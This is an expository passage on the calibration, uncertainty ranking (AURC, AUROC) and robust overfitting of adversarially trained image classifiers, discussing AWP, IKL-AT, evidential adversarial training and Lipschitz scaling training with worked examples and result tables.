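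Accuracy is 85% on clean images and 45% under attack in every row. Fitting the temperature on clean images calibrates the network perfectly on them but more than doubles the ECE under attack, because correcting the underconfidence on clean images raises confidence on every image. Fitting it on adversarial images has the opposite effect. No single temperature works for both, and someone using the network generally doesn't know which images an attacker has changed.

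A temperature fitted on clean images can also help under attack if the network is overconfident on both. With top logits of 5 and 4 instead of 3 and 2.5, the fitted temperature would be 1.27, and the ECE under attack would drop from 0.41 to 0.27. The network would still be badly overconfident on adversarial images, because a temperature fitted at 85% clean accuracy is too low for 45% accuracy under attack.

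The same reasoning applies to a network that has already overfitted. Yu and colleagues' ResNet-18 was 41% accurate under PGD at its last checkpoint, with an estimated mean confidence of 0.84. A high enough temperature would lower the mean confidence to 0.41 and could remove most of the ECE on those adversarial examples, but robust accuracy would still be nine points below its peak. A method can therefore have a low ECE at the end of training without having prevented robust overfitting.

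Better robust accuracy does not guarantee better calibration either. At the best checkpoint, Yu and colleagues' label refinement was more robust than plain training but worse calibrated under Square Attack.

### Whether AWP improves the ranking of predictions

Some uses of confidence depend only on how it ranks predictions. In selective classification, for example, a system might act on its most confident predictions and pass the rest to a person. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, tested how well adversarially trained networks do this. The methods they compared include plain adversarial training and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which greatly reduces robust overfitting in other experiments.

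One of their measures is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Coverage is the share of predictions that the system accepts, starting with the most certain, and risk is the error rate among those it accepts. AURC averages the risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. If a network makes four predictions that are, in order of certainty, right, right, wrong and right, the risk is 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4 as coverage grows from one prediction to four, which averages 0.15. If the wrong prediction were the least certain, the risks would be 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, averaging 0.06. AURC improves if the network makes fewer mistakes or ranks its mistakes lower in certainty. It does not measure calibration, because lowering all the confidences without changing their order leaves it the same.

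Sournac and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with three random seeds and several kinds of data augmentation. The table gives AURC multiplied by 100, with the standard deviation across seeds.

| Augmentation | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) | AURC, clean | AURC, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Plain | 85.11 | 51.63 | 3.40 ± 0.60 | 15.44 ± 0.41 |
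| | AWP | 85.28 | 53.57 | 3.65 ± 0.28 | 14.62 ± 0.44 |
| Cutout | Plain | 84.42 | 52.07 | 3.78 ± 0.17 | 15.30 ± 0.32 |
| | AWP | 82.65 | 52.70 | 5.01 ± 0.19 | 15.72 ± 0.32 |
| AutoAugment | Plain | 84.91 | 50.68 | 4.09 ± 0.43 | 16.91 ± 0.43 |
| | AWP | 83.86 | 52.31 | 4.93 ± 0.08 | 16.36 ± 0.23 |

With basic augmentation, AWP lowers AURC under attack from 15.44 to 14.62, an improvement only about as large as the two standard deviations combined. On clean images, AURC rises from 3.40 to 3.65, which is within the spread between seeds. With cutout, AWP makes AURC worse on both clean and attacked images, even though AutoAttack accuracy rises slightly.

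Where AWP helps, it reduces the number of mistakes. Sournac and colleagues also report AUROC, which measures only ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen mistake gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct prediction. With basic augmentation, AWP lowered AUROC from 97.5% to 96.6% under attack and from 86.8% to 85.1% on clean images. AWP also lowered AUROC with cutout and AutoAugment.

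AUROC is higher under attack than on clean images, probably because AutoAttack stops once it has changed a prediction. Many of the mistakes it causes would then have low confidence and be easy to rank below correct predictions. PGD keeps increasing the loss, which makes it a harder test of uncertainty. Sournac and colleagues ran PGD for 100 steps and measured AUGRC, their preferred variant of AURC, which counts accepted mistakes as a share of all predictions. For plain training with cutout, AUGRC was 12.20 under AutoAttack and 15.54 under PGD, although AutoAttack reduces accuracy more. Adding AWP improved AUGRC to 14.96 under PGD but made little difference under AutoAttack, where it was 12.30.

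These results probably describe networks near their peak robust accuracy. The plain network's AutoAttack accuracy of 51.63% is close to the 51.94% that Zhang and colleagues found at the best checkpoint of a WideResNet-34, and well above the 45.84% they found at the last checkpoint. If so, the comparison leaves out most of AWP's benefit against robust overfitting, and the gap in AURC could be larger at the end of training.

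### More robust networks that rank their mistakes worse

Sournac and colleagues found that higher robust accuracy often did not improve selective classification. IKL-AT, which trains the network to give similar predictions on clean and perturbed images, reached 56.18% accuracy under AutoAttack with basic augmentation, 4.6 points more than plain training. Its AURC under attack was only slightly better, at 14.89, and on clean images it was worse, at 4.75 compared with 3.40. Its AUROC under attack was 93.2%, more than four points lower than plain training's, so although IKL-AT made fewer mistakes, its confidence scores were worse at separating them from correct predictions.

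In tests with another augmentation method, AugMix, most predictions had to be rejected to keep the error rate at 5% under AutoAttack. Only 23% of IKL-AT's predictions could be accepted, and 26% of those from TRADES with AWP.

The method that Sournac and colleagues propose, evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), trains the network's uncertainty directly. For each class the network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence e, and the class probabilities come from α = e + 1:

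$$p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{\sum_j \alpha_j}$$

With three classes and evidence of 7, 1 and 0, the values of α are 8, 2 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.73, 0.18 and 0.09. Values of 80, 20 and 10 would give the same probabilities but represent total evidence of 107 instead of 8. The training attack searches for the perturbation that changes log α the most. The loss combines a classification term on clean images with a penalty for that change, so it discourages shifts in both the probabilities and the amount of evidence.

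With basic augmentation, EV-AT had an AURC of 2.78 on clean images and 13.39 under AutoAttack, both the best in the comparison. Its accuracy was 88.16% on clean images and 55.38% under attack, where IKL-AT was slightly more accurate.

EV-AT also includes AWP, and Sournac and colleagues tested the method with and without it. In that experiment, which used AugMix, adding AWP raised AutoAttack accuracy from 49.97% to 56.15% and improved AURC under attack from 17.99 to 13.46. AURC on clean images barely changed, from 3.50 to 3.56. AWP therefore helped much more here than in plain adversarial training, but again only under attack.

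### Setting the scale of the logits during training

Chiron and colleagues asked whether a correction like temperature scaling, made during training, could improve robustness as well as calibration. Their networks have a limit L, the Lipschitz constant, on how fast the logits can change as the image changes:

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x - x'\|_2$$

Dividing a network's logits by T also divides L by T, so the two numbers have the same effect on the scale of the logits. But rescaling a trained network does not make it more robust. Suppose the correct class leads by 4 and no allowed perturbation can reduce that lead by more than 3. With T = 2, the lead becomes 2 and the largest reduction becomes 1.5, so the prediction survives in both cases, with the same relative margin.

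Limiting L during training is different because it changes what the network learns. A small L generally makes the network more robust but less accurate. It also restricts how sharply the probabilities can change between similar images, which leads to underconfidence. When Chiron and colleagues trained networks with different fixed limits, those with a low L were underconfident, those with a high L were overconfident, and calibration was best at about L = 32.

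Rescaling the network trained with L = 1 gave a very different result. It was best calibrated when its logits were 1.85 times as large, which corresponds to an L of only 1.85. Chiron and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to accuracy. The tightly limited network makes more mistakes, so it must be less confident to be well calibrated. We therefore can't use a temperature fitted to one network to choose the limit for training another.

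Their method, Lipschitz scaling training (LiST), adjusts the limit as training proceeds. After each epoch it fits a temperature on held-out images and sets

$$L \leftarrow L/T$$

If the fitted temperature is 1.25, the network is overconfident, so LiST lowers the limit L from 40 to 32. Early in training the network is underconfident, so LiST raises the limit. Later the network becomes overconfident, and LiST lowers the limit until the fitted temperature settles at 1. Runs that started from four different limits all converged to the same value. LiST then fixes the limit and adds the held-out images to the training set.

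Chiron and colleagues report that the resulting networks are well calibrated without further correction, with competitive accuracy and robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. However, requiring calibration gives only one trade-off between accuracy and robustness, which may not be the most robust one. To get other trade-offs, they subtract an offset from the correct class's logit in the training loss, so the network has to score the correct class higher by a wider margin. Changing the offset and using LiST to find a new limit each time gives a range of calibrated networks, some more accurate and some more robust.

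This is good evidence that a model can be both robust and well calibrated on clean images, but it isn't evidence about robust overfitting, because LiST gets its robustness from limiting L rather than from adversarial training. The held-out images used to set the limit are also unperturbed, so a model can have a fitted temperature of 1 on them, as in the invented example above, and still be severely overconfident under attack.
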